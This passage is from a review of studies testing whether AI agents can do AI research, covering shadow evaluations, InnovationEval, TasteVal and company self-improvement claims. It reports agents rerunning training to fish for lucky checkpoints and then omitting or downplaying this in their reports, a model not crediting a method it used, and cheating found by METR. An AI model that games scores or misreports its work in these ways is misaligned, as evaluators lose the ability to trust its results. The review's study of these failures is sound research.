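| Obvious formatting errors | 7 of 11 | Both papers were too long |
| Lying about an experiment | 4 of 11 | Not found in the final papers |

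The collaborators were therefore too pessimistic about engineering and honesty. The result on the main question should have surprised few of them. Someone who gave each paper a 30% chance of success, and treated the two outcomes as independent, would expect both to fail 49% of the time, so the rejections alone shouldn't change that person's view very much. The low scores and the logs are more informative.

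### A second model and scaffold

OpenClaw might have limited Opus 4.8's performance, so the team repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Whenever the agent stopped early, a loop had another copy of the model review the paper, then restarted the agent with that review.

GPT-5.6 Sol also produced a negative result based on too little data, with no new contribution, in a draft with badly formatted figures. But it made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying different hypotheses before it began to test its best candidate at scale. It did find and use a dataset with real shifts, which the detector agent running on Opus 4.8 had largely failed to do.

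The rerun makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failures. But it was a single run on one of the two questions, the team spent less time adapting the scaffold, and the study doesn't report an author's score for the draft.

### Objections to the shadow evaluations

Two papers are a very small sample, since an agent that could pass half of all such tests would still fail both a quarter of the time. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the failures recurred in all five of their runs, including two early ones that used Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning. This is good evidence that the agents' behaviour was not due to chance, but all five runs used the same two questions. Both questions called for a new method or a new way of seeing a problem, and agents might do better on a project that only slightly extends earlier work.

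The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which could have influenced their grading. For example, in a side comment marked as unsuitable for the review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper missed the point of the human one. That would be an unfair criticism, because the agent had never seen the human paper. The graders also coauthored the evaluation, and one author of the detector paper is on its core team.

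Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the bias but argue that the papers were clearly poor. The AI reviews support this argument, because the AI reviewers had not written a rival paper and still made many of the same complaints. Bias could easily turn a 3 into a 2, but it is unlikely to explain why the detector paper, after a handful of failed attempts, claimed that something was impossible. Bias could decide the result for a better agent whose paper was near the borderline.

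Faults in the scaffold may have done some harm. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 resets in the detector run and five in the personas run, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. The team argues that the resets had little effect because the run with more of them didn't produce a worse paper, but this is a weak argument because the two runs were on different questions. The rerun in Codex is better evidence that the scaffold didn't cause most of the failures. Lost memory could still explain some of the drift from instructions, although the personas agent had abandoned its exploration plan after only five hours.

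The agents also had to produce a paper, whereas a researcher who found nothing worth publishing could decide not to submit. This requirement may have pushed the detector agent towards its negative result. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a person would have changed course while there was still time. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by giving a researcher the same question and six days. The original authors took months and used far more computing power on their papers as a whole. The team's best reply is that each agent had to answer only one question from a paper, and that the agents running on Opus 4.8 left much of their budget unused.

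Some members of the core team have publicly argued that AI systems are unlikely to improve themselves into runaway superintelligence soon. Such views could influence many decisions in an open-ended evaluation, such as which questions to set and how to describe a failure. The team recruited coauthors with different views, recorded their forecasts in advance and published the expert reviews. It published the logs for only one of the two papers because the other was not yet public. In their essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say they would like "adversarial collaborators", people who expect the opposite result, to join the core team in future. For now, readers can check the interpretation of the personas run more easily than the choice of questions.

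### InnovationEval

Epoch AI's InnovationEval uses a metric instead of expert reviewers to test whether an agent can invent a machine learning method as good as one that people recently published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a form of post-training in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

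Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper and worked without internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, or about four months of computing on one GPU. They had to devise, program and test a new post-training method, and keep improving it until it beat a strong existing one. As in a shadow evaluation, the agents had to choose what to try, but the evaluators had already decided what would count as success.

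GPT-5.6 Sol was the only one to improve on the existing method. On a generous reading, its method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the parts of the method within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. To illustrate the effect of training time with invented numbers, suppose the existing method scores 60 and SDPO scores 70. A method that eventually reaches 63.5 achieves 35% of the gain, but if it had reached only 61.5 when SDPO finished training, it would have achieved 15% in the same time. Comparing methods at similar training times is reasonable because a company with enough time to run the slower method could instead train for longer with SDPO.

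Even that 15% seems to have come from older methods that GPT-5.6 Sol had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

#### Reruns and misleading reports

When they struggled to make progress, both agents repeated almost identical training runs. Their logs show that both recognised lucky runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model in training). Fable 5's final report mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some metrics, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report left them out.

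The reports also described the new methods in detail without making clear that they did little or had come from earlier work. Owen and Bye say the reports weren't directly untrue, but someone who relied on them would have believed that both agents had invented something useful. The evaluators had to check every result themselves.

In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote down its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. This may be because an agent has more to gain from lucky reruns when it has a score to beat than when a reviewer reads its whole paper. But these were single runs with different instructions, so the difference may have another cause. One honest negative result is also little reassurance about GPT-5.6 Sol's honesty, given how often METR (2026) had caught it cheating.

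#### Models that knew the answer

While Epoch AI was finishing the study, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. The models' training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both models showed signs of having memorised its details. The study could therefore test whether they could make the method work, but no longer whether they could invent it.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by starting from a partial version of SDPO. It didn't credit the method, though it had searched the supplied code for the name "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but dropped it after several bad results. It then presented a different change as its main new idea, though that change contributed little to its score. In another test, the evaluators gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of these attempts scored as well as the original.

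Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks. This is compatible with the shadow evaluations, where the agents handled the engineering without much trouble, because running an experiment successfully is easier than making a new method work. When a method that is known to work gives bad results, the likely cause is a mistake in the code or settings, and a good researcher would look for it. Weaker models in Prime Intellect's speedrun experiment also failed to look for such mistakes.

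#### Is SDPO a fair standard?

InnovationEval has so far used only one human paper, and it was a successful one. Other researchers presumably tried to improve post-training at about the same time and found nothing worth publishing. An agent that falls short of SDPO may therefore still be as good as many researchers in the field. This objection doesn't change the assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5, because neither invented anything that clearly helped, but it will matter more as scores rise.

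Fable 5's InnovationEval result may also understate what the underlying model can do, if the limits Anthropic placed on its abilities in leading-edge AI research applied there. Kirgis and colleagues left Fable 5 out of their study because of those limits. However, it did better than any other model in Prime Intellect's speedrun experiment.

### ResearchGym and a study in the natural sciences

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, applied a similar design to five papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025. They kept each paper's data, scoring code and older methods for comparison, but removed the new method. The agent had to invent its own method and try to beat the older ones. The topics ranged from reinforcement learning to explaining predictions about time series. They divided each paper's experiments into smaller tasks, 39 in all. To check their setup,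 they put the missing methods back and came close to the published scores.

An agent based on GPT-5 made three attempts at each paper, with up to 24 hours on one graphics chip. It beat the older methods in only one of the 15 attempts, and in that attempt it also beat the human authors' method. On average, it completed 26.5% of the smaller tasks. With so few attempts, the true success rate for beating the older methods could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 32%. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 showed a similar gap between their best and usual results. All these models are about a year old or more, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents.

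ResearchGym also normalises its scores, but it divides the agent's result by the human method's, so an agent can score high without discovering anything. If the older method scores 70 and the human one 80, an agent that repeats the older method gets 70/80, or 0.88. InnovationEval, which measures the agent's share of the human method's gain, would give it 0.

A program graded the agents' work in ResearchGym, but Garikaparthi and colleagues also read the logs and found several of the same faults as the shadow evaluations. The agents were impatient, managed time and money badly, and were overconfident in weak hypotheses. Because ResearchGym used different models, scaffolds and questions, this makes it less likely that Kirgis and colleagues simply found the failures they expected. *MLS-Bench* also found that agents could adjust settings more easily than they could invent methods.

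Ahmed and colleagues tried a related approach in *Real science is harder than benchmarks* (2026), which Kirgis and colleagues describe briefly. Specialised AI systems wrote full research papers in the natural sciences, and experts compared each one with a human original. The originals were already public, so contamination is a greater risk than in a shadow evaluation. But the experts had not written the originals, so they had less reason to prefer the human approach.

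### What each kind of grader can find

The detector paper shows how differently the two kinds of grader can judge the same work. On artificially shifted data, the agent's detector beat two published methods, which would have counted as a success on a benchmark that used only those data. Nguyen saw that the detector was essentially an old method, and that the agent had used its own version of one of the published methods in the comparison even though the original code was public. On real data, the detector's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5, and the agent hadn't compared the detector with the published methods on those data.

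Nguyen could also confirm from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work. The agent was right about its experiments but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Few conference reviewers would know the problem well enough to recognize this so confidently.

Author grading also resembles how many forecasters expect companies to use agents, with researchers handing over whole projects and judging the results. In that setting, it matters whether the person who set the question finds the answer useful. Africa and Nguyen mostly did not, though they found something of value in each case they reviewed.

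A metric makes it easier to measure small amounts of progress and to compare agents. The difference between 35% and 15% of SDPO's gain has a clear meaning, and another team could repeat the measurement. Different people scored the personas paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1, so nobody can say how much better the 2 is. If a new agent got a 3 on another question, that might reflect progress, an easier question or a more lenient reviewer. With a metric, an agent can also get credit for an approach that the original authors dislike or never considered, as happened in ResearchGym when the agent beat the human method.

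Metrics take less human work in principle, but InnovationEval didn't save much. To get from the agents' claims to the 15%, people had to read the reports, compare them with the logs, exclude the lucky reruns and trace where the ideas came from. The authors did some of the same work in the shadow evaluations. TasteVal avoids part of it by having a fixed coding agent run the experiments, so the model under test only designs and interprets them.

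The answers also don't stay hidden. The personas paper is already public, and SDPO was in the training data of new models before Epoch AI had finished its study. Evaluators can find new papers, but then successive models are tested on different questions. If they keep the old questions, a later model may do better only because the answer was in its training data.

### Newer models

Agents have improved since these tests. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 on more papers, with better scaffolds. Evidence from other kinds of task gives only a rough idea of what to expect.

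They supported their claim that agents don't learn well from failure by citing an Epoch AI test in which Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complicated board game. The models could keep notes on what they had learned, but they played no better after 30 games. The best models now do improve with practice. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4 improved substantially over ten games. This may not carry over to backtracking in research, because a board game gives clear feedback after every attempt and a research project often doesn't.

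The newest models still fall short on less clearly defined work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

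## Measuring research judgement on its own

In the shadow evaluations, agents ran experiments well but made poor decisions about them. A test of a whole project mixes these two abilities, so several groups have tried to test the decisions separately. They use the word "taste" for at least three skills:

- choosing problems, or deciding which questions are worth months of work
- choosing experiments, or deciding what to try on a given problem and what to conclude from the results
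- judging proposals, or telling which of other people's ideas are worth pursuing

*TastyBench*, an early attempt from December 2025 to measure research judgement, calls the choice of problem strategic taste and compares it to picking a mountain. Tactical taste is knowing how to climb the mountain, meaning how to work on the chosen problem. It is an open question whether a person or model with one kind of taste also has the other.

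### How TasteVal works

TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tests how well a model chooses experiments. The model under test, called the Researcher, may not write or run experiment code. It describes each experiment in words, and a second agent, the Coder, programs it, runs it and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether a person or a model is directing it. Two other language models check the messages. One rejects descriptions that contain code or leave research decisions to the Coder. The other rejects reports in which the Coder interprets the results or suggests what to try next.

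The eight tasks are secret, to prevent contamination, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one that they didn't use. In it, the Researcher selects 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) of training text for a small language model from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The score is the model's average loss across the languages, weighted equally. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu, and much of it is menus, spam and cookie notices. The Researcher has to decide how much text to take from each language, what to filter out and how often to repeat the scarce Zulu pages. A sensible first experiment gives every language an equal share with no filtering, which uses the Zulu text between four and five times. Later experiments can test whether filtering helps.

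People and models each get 40 hours of computing time and see a validation score after each submission. The final result comes from a hidden test set. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of the 24 experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand, and didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

### The compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by how much computing it saves:

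compute multiplier = expert's computing time to reach a score / model's computing time to reach the same score

Two runs rarely end on the same score, so the comparison uses the worse of the two final scores. It counts the whole budget of the run that ended on that score as its computing time. Suppose the expert ends on 1.0 after 40 hours, and the model passes 1.0 after 20 hours and ends on 1.5. The multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model instead ends on 0.8 after 40 hours, and the expert passed 0.8 after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. When a model is far from the expert's level, Jaffe and Sherburn first compare it with GPT-4 or Claude Opus 5, then convert the result.

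A multiplier of 2 means the model needs half the time on the same chip. It doesn't mean a company could manage with half as many chips, because researchers can learn more from experiments run one after another than from experiments run side by side.

The table also gives each model's final score, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert attempt gets 1.

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
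|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31 to 1.09 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 | 0.22 |

The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier can differ between them by a factor of ten or more. Of the models in the table, only Opus 5.5 clearly beats the experts. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because it compares their average over six runs with the best of at least two experts on each task. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

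### Why the multiplier grows faster than the final score

Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with 14.0 months before that. Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months, with no significant change in the trend.

The two trends are compatible because progress on a task slows as a run goes on. Suppose an expert scores 0.7 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. A model that finishes with 0.7 has a multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25. One that finishes with 0.9 has a multiplier of 0.5, and one that finishes with 1.0 has a multiplier of 1. A model that scores 10% higher than the expert throughout will pass 1.0 soon after 20 hours, so its multiplier is nearly 2. The multiplier roughly doubles at each step, but the required increase in final score shrinks from 29% to about 10%. Steady growth in final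 scores could therefore make the multiplier grow faster as models approach and pass the expert.

One of Jaffe and Sherburn's checks fits this explanation. When they counted only the early hours of each run, where scores rise more steeply, the two trends moved closer together. The multiplier's doubling time rose, while the doubling time for final scores fell to 10.5 months with a five-hour limit. Newer models also make better use of the later hours. After the thirtieth hour, 21% of GPT-5's runs improved, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's.

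The faster trend is the one to use for estimating how much computing time a better model would save, but it doesn't mean that the quality of the results is doubling every three months.

### Still a fixed metric

TasteVal separates judgement from programming, but the model still has to improve a number that somebody else chose. The argument that a fixed metric settles much of the research in advance therefore applies here too. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they don't test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. They also made the tasks easy to score, usually in under ten minutes and with little noise, which is often impossible in real research.

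To see how much the models depended on the score, the researchers hid it on four of the tasks and described the goal only vaguely. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had been able to see the score, so the lower figures probably underestimate how the models would compare with people under the same conditions. Both models sensibly built their own tests, but Opus 4.5 mostly took its test data from its training data, and the results often predicted the real score poorly.

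The tasks also seem to reward skilful use of known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5 classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and it found no components that were new to the literature in those or in about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The experts' submissions had no new components by this standard either. Of these, 72% combined published methods, 20% tuned an existing one and 8% changed a method's structure. TasteVal therefore can't show whether a model that beats the experts could invent a method.

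The logs show that Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, a weakness not reflected in its average multiplier, which was above 1. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Failing to repeat experiments may matter little on tasks designed to have low noise, but it could be a serious problem in research where most apparent improvements are due to chance.

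### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Choosing a problem is harder to test, because nobody knows in advance which ideas will work. One approach is to have experts judge the ideas. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 49 researchers in language processing to each propose one new way of prompting language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. A language model put all the ideas into the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing which ones the agent had written.

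The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ideas, at 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84, but the overall scores were not significantly different. The human ideas were not the writers' best. Most of the writers had thought of theirs on the spot, and on average they ranked them in the top 43% of their past ideas. Reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues split them into two groups, the groups agreed on which ideas ranked high or low 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

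The agent was better at producing ideas than at choosing among them. It wrote 4,000 ideas per topic, of which about 200 were distinct, and then ranked them. When one of the researchers picked the best 49 by hand, only 17 were among the agent's top choices. The hand-picked set scored 5.34 overall, compared with 4.85 for the agent's selection.

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the follow-up study, tested what happens when people carry out such ideas. It randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from the first study. Humans had written 19 of the ideas, and AI had generated the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and a short paper, and could change experimental details but not the method itself. New reviewers then graded the results blind.

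| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure and ended up behind the human ideas. Their scores fell further than the human ideas' scores by a statistically significant amount, but the final gap between the two is not significant when each idea counts once. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, and weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

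Luck explains part of the drop. The AI ideas in the follow-up had first scored about half a point higher overall than the average for the agent's selection, so some decline was likely, but they fell by two points. In the first study, reviewers had often assumed that a method would work and judged how exciting that would be. Once they had results, they noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and methods that barely beat a simple prompt.

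Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, so the scores don't describe current models. But an evaluation that judges only the proposal can still give high scores to ideas that merely sound good.

### Choosing between proposals

If reviewers can misjudge proposals this badly, a model that judges them well would be valuable. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this for proposals in AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

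At first, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements in which a researcher was strongly confident. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues also required the two proposals' scores to differ by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers on these pairs 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

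The best of 19 models, Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and almost all the others scored within the range expected from guessing. Even the 60% could be luck. On 92 pairs, the score of a model that guesses has a standard deviation of about five percentage points, so the best of 19 such models, guessing independently, would score about 60% on average.

The evidence for Fable 5 is somewhat better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, where it scored 69%. In the other 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, although they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points.

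The 77% comes from researchers who had discussed the proposals, which the models did not do. It also covers only pairs where at least one researcher was sure of the answer. The result therefore shows that models do worse than researchers under those conditions, but not how they compare with a researcher reading two ordinary proposals alone.

### Comparing proposals with later papers

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) judged agents' research proposals against what researchers did next, instead of asking experts for the right answer. The agents received the literature on four areas of AI up to the end of 2025 and wrote proposals, which the study compared with papers from January to August 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents reached about 26% of the human level for citing the same literature as those papers and 18% for having the same ideas.

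The human level is the rate at which the 2026 papers match one another, which is also low. A language model compared the ideas part by part, including the problem, the approach and the research plan. Among human papers on automated research, 19% shared a problem with another human paper, but only 4.5% shared an approach. Proposals that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote without an assigned topic matched the problem of 2.1% of the human papers and the approach of 0.3%. Even with up to 17 times as many proposals, the match rates stayed far below the human level.

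A proposal that matches no paper might still be a good idea that people have missed. To check, Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers rate 96 proposals and 96 of the papers without being told the source. The reviewers rated the AI proposals 50 out of 100 for expected success and the papers 71. The gap was 26 points between unmatched proposals and unmatched papers, and 15 between matched ones, which suggests that most of the unmatched proposals were weaker ideas rather than good ones that people had missed.

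However, the reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals and 39% of the papers were AI-generated, so many reviewers probably recognised the source. The papers also had an advantage because people usually publish ideas after experiments have supported them. None of the six models was among the strongest from the leading developers, so the results may not apply to those models.

### Whether agreement is the right standard

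Agreement with researchers is a reasonable target for a model that will give feedback to colleagues in their place. Measuring agreement can also reveal consistent biases. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research showing that AI-written reviews place too much emphasis on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews.

But scoring a model by its agreement with experts would penalise it for seeing something they had missed. Researchers can also disagree without either being mistaken. Baig and colleagues used transcripts of the discussions to attribute 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal. They attributed another 44% to different expectations about what would work, or different weight given to importance, novelty and ease. *TIGER* (2026) treats taste as the preferences of a particular researcher, so by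 its definition two people can disagree and both have good taste.

Later publication shows what people chose to do, which may not have been the best choice. One of the 2026 papers in IdeaTaste covered models divided into parts called experts, which a computer has to keep fetching from slower memory. Its method was to retrain the model to reuse the experts it had just fetched. An AI proposed predicting which experts would be needed and fetching them early. That counts as a mismatch on approach, but it could be a good solution to the same problem.

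The ratings in IdeaTaste also give a reason to doubt that matching human ideas measures quality. Llama 4 Scout, a 2025 model from Meta, matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the models that matched the fewest, but it received the highest ratings of the six models, close to those of the human papers. The ranking by ratings is rough because only 16 proposals per model were rated.

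Citations have similar faults. *TastyBench* asked models to predict which of 38 papers would gain citations fastest, and found that the leading models of late 2025 did poorly. But it had no human baseline. Its developers also suspect that citations partly reflect the authors' prestige and access to computing power. All the papers had been published, so the test couldn't show whether a model recognises an idea that will fail.

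The most convincing standard for judging an idea is the result when somebody tries it. This standard also takes the most work to apply. The 43 projects in Si and colleagues' follow-up took about 4,400 hours, and reviewers still had to judge the results. TasteVal gets its outcomes with far less effort, but only for problems that come with a score.

### Beating experts and still failing at projects

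TasteVal's results seem to conflict with the failures in open-ended tests, and the use of newer models doesn't fully explain the difference. Opus 4.8 matched the best experts' final scores on TasteVal, yet it wrote the two papers that experts rejected in the shadow evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol came close to the experts on TasteVal but fell far short of the human method in InnovationEval.

TasteVal takes several difficult decisions away from the model. It requires the Researcher to use the whole computing budget, and it supplies the data used to test whether a method works. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves how much computing to use and what to test on, and they often chose badly. TasteVal also gives the Researcher a score after each submission, which shows whether the latest idea helped. An agent writing a paper has to recognize for itself when its main idea has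 failed, then decide whether to repair it or start again.

The evaluations also differ in the kind of solution they accept. On TasteVal, a model can beat an expert by combining published methods more efficiently, while InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations required something new. A researcher could be excellent at the first kind of work and still be poor at the second.

This matters because some forecasts treat taste as a single quantity. Jaffe and Sherburn put their recent trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model in which better taste alone can keep AI progress accelerating. The estimated probability of that outcome rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that skills TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve as fast as the choice of experiments. If those skills improve more slowly, the 88% is too high.

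## Why claims about automated AI research have had little evidence

Forecasts like that 88% depend partly on skills that researchers have barely begun to measure. AI companies have more direct evidence, because they can watch their own staff work with their newest models, but they publish only some of it. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, the company uses internal data to argue that AI is already speeding up AI development. A month later, OpenAI announced that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, by itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Outsiders can check very little of the evidence for these claims:

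| Claim | What the company measured | Who judged it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude succeeds in 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions | Staff sessions with Claude Code | Claude | Nothing |
| Claude picks a better next step than a researcher 64% of the time | 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour | Claude | Nothing |
| Engineers add eight times as much code per day as in 2024 | Lines of code | Anthropic | Nothing |
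| Research staff produce about four times as much with AI | A poll of 130 employees | The employees | The survey method |
| Sol post-trained Luna | One training job | OpenAI | A partly redacted prompt, and Luna itself |
| OpenAI's researchers work faster with Sol | Tokens, experiments and code changes per researcher | OpenAI | Nothing |

### Anthropic's internal figures

The success rate was 76% in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. A session counts as a success if Claude Code clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it counted or how often a person would have agreed with the judge.

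Anthropic calls a task open-ended when it has no clear specification and the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. In its example, a software upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. The work was difficult and valuable, but the engineer could tell that it had succeeded because the crashes stopped. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no such signal, so a 76% success rate on open-ended tasks is compatible with the two rejected papers in those evaluations.

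The mix of tasks may also have changed. The rise overstates Claude's progress if staff learned to give it problems it handles well, or understates it if they began to trust it with harder ones.

Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring research judgement. The company found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive direction. It showed a model the work up to that point and asked what the model would do next. A separate copy of Claude then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview won 64%. With 129 moments, each percentage is uncertain by about eight points. The judge could also see how the session had turned out, so it knew that the researcher's choice had gone badly, but nobody had tried the model's.

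Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher's decision could be improved on, and it warns that the test isn't a fair comparison of people and models. It repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If both figures hold in general, models would beat researchers' choices more than half the time only if more than two-thirds of those choices were detours.

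In the essay's most repeatable measurement, Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI model, asks it to make the program run faster, and measures the speedup. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends on how slow the original program was, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52-times figure alone.

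### What Sol did for Luna

An OpenAI researcher used a short, loosely worded prompt to have Sol find the right training configuration, choose the chips, start the training and check that it was running properly. Kathy Shi of OpenAI said in the presentation that a team of senior researchers might once have done this.

Jason Liu, another employee, later explained that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training. Sol adapted it for a smaller model and ran the job. Liu estimated that without Sol, the work would have taken two researchers perhaps two extra weeks, and called it "still a huge deal". That saving is impressive for an agent with so little instruction, but people had designed most of the recipe, so the episode is mainly evidence that Sol can implement one. OpenAI also hasn't shown how Luna compares with a version that people post-trained. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6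 System Card* (2026), the safety document for these models, doesn't mention the episode in its section on self-improvement.

OpenAI's evidence that its own research has sped up consists mostly of figures on how much its staff use AI. During internal testing of Sol, the average researcher's daily token output more than doubled from its previous peak. Over six months, the share of OpenAI's computing power that went to internal coding models grew 100-fold. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledges that such figures don't directly measure research progress. Token counts also include the work agents do on ideas that fail.

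Later claims have been even harder to assess. In September 2026, OpenAI said that other models had played a significant role in supervising the training of GPT-6 Astra (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Supervision could mean anything from marking answers to deciding when to restart a failed run, which would be very different degrees of automation. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 in June, it said that a model trained by Mythos 5 had outperformed one recently published in *Science* while being 100 times smaller. Anthropic promised to publish the results "in the coming months", so readers of the announcement had no evidence to examine.

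### How companies decide whether a model has crossed a threshold

Several AI companies have safety frameworks that specify which abilities would require stronger safeguards. Under these frameworks, a company has to judge each new model's abilities, and its judgments are a useful check on its more promotional statements. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defined High ability in AI self-improvement as roughly equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

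In July 2026, OpenAI concluded that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached High. It had used five tests:

- finding 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix
- writing fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware
- speeding up the training of a small language model on one H100 chip
- a shorter version of PostTrainBench, with five hours per attempt
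- a revised MLE-bench with 72 problems, including competitions from 2025 and 2026

The score on the third test is the fraction of training time saved. The best human solution saves 72.38%, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast. OpenAI notes that improving such a small training program doesn't show that a model could design and run a leading model's training. OpenAI also found that Sol often fell back on a narrow set of strategies on the PostTrainBench tasks.

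All five tests give the model a goal, so none of them shows whether it can choose its own. OpenAI also doesn't explain what combination of scores would have counted as High, so the decision rests on the company's judgement of whether success on these tasks would make a model as useful as a mid-career engineer. OpenAI cited METR's verdict on Sol as outside support, but that verdict relied partly on OpenAI's own results.

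The verdict changed four months later, when OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in self-improvement, but not the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI called Astra the first such model it had deployed externally, which leaves open whether it already had others in-house. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI for admitting this, but doubted that the company's extra monitoring would be enough when it mattered most.

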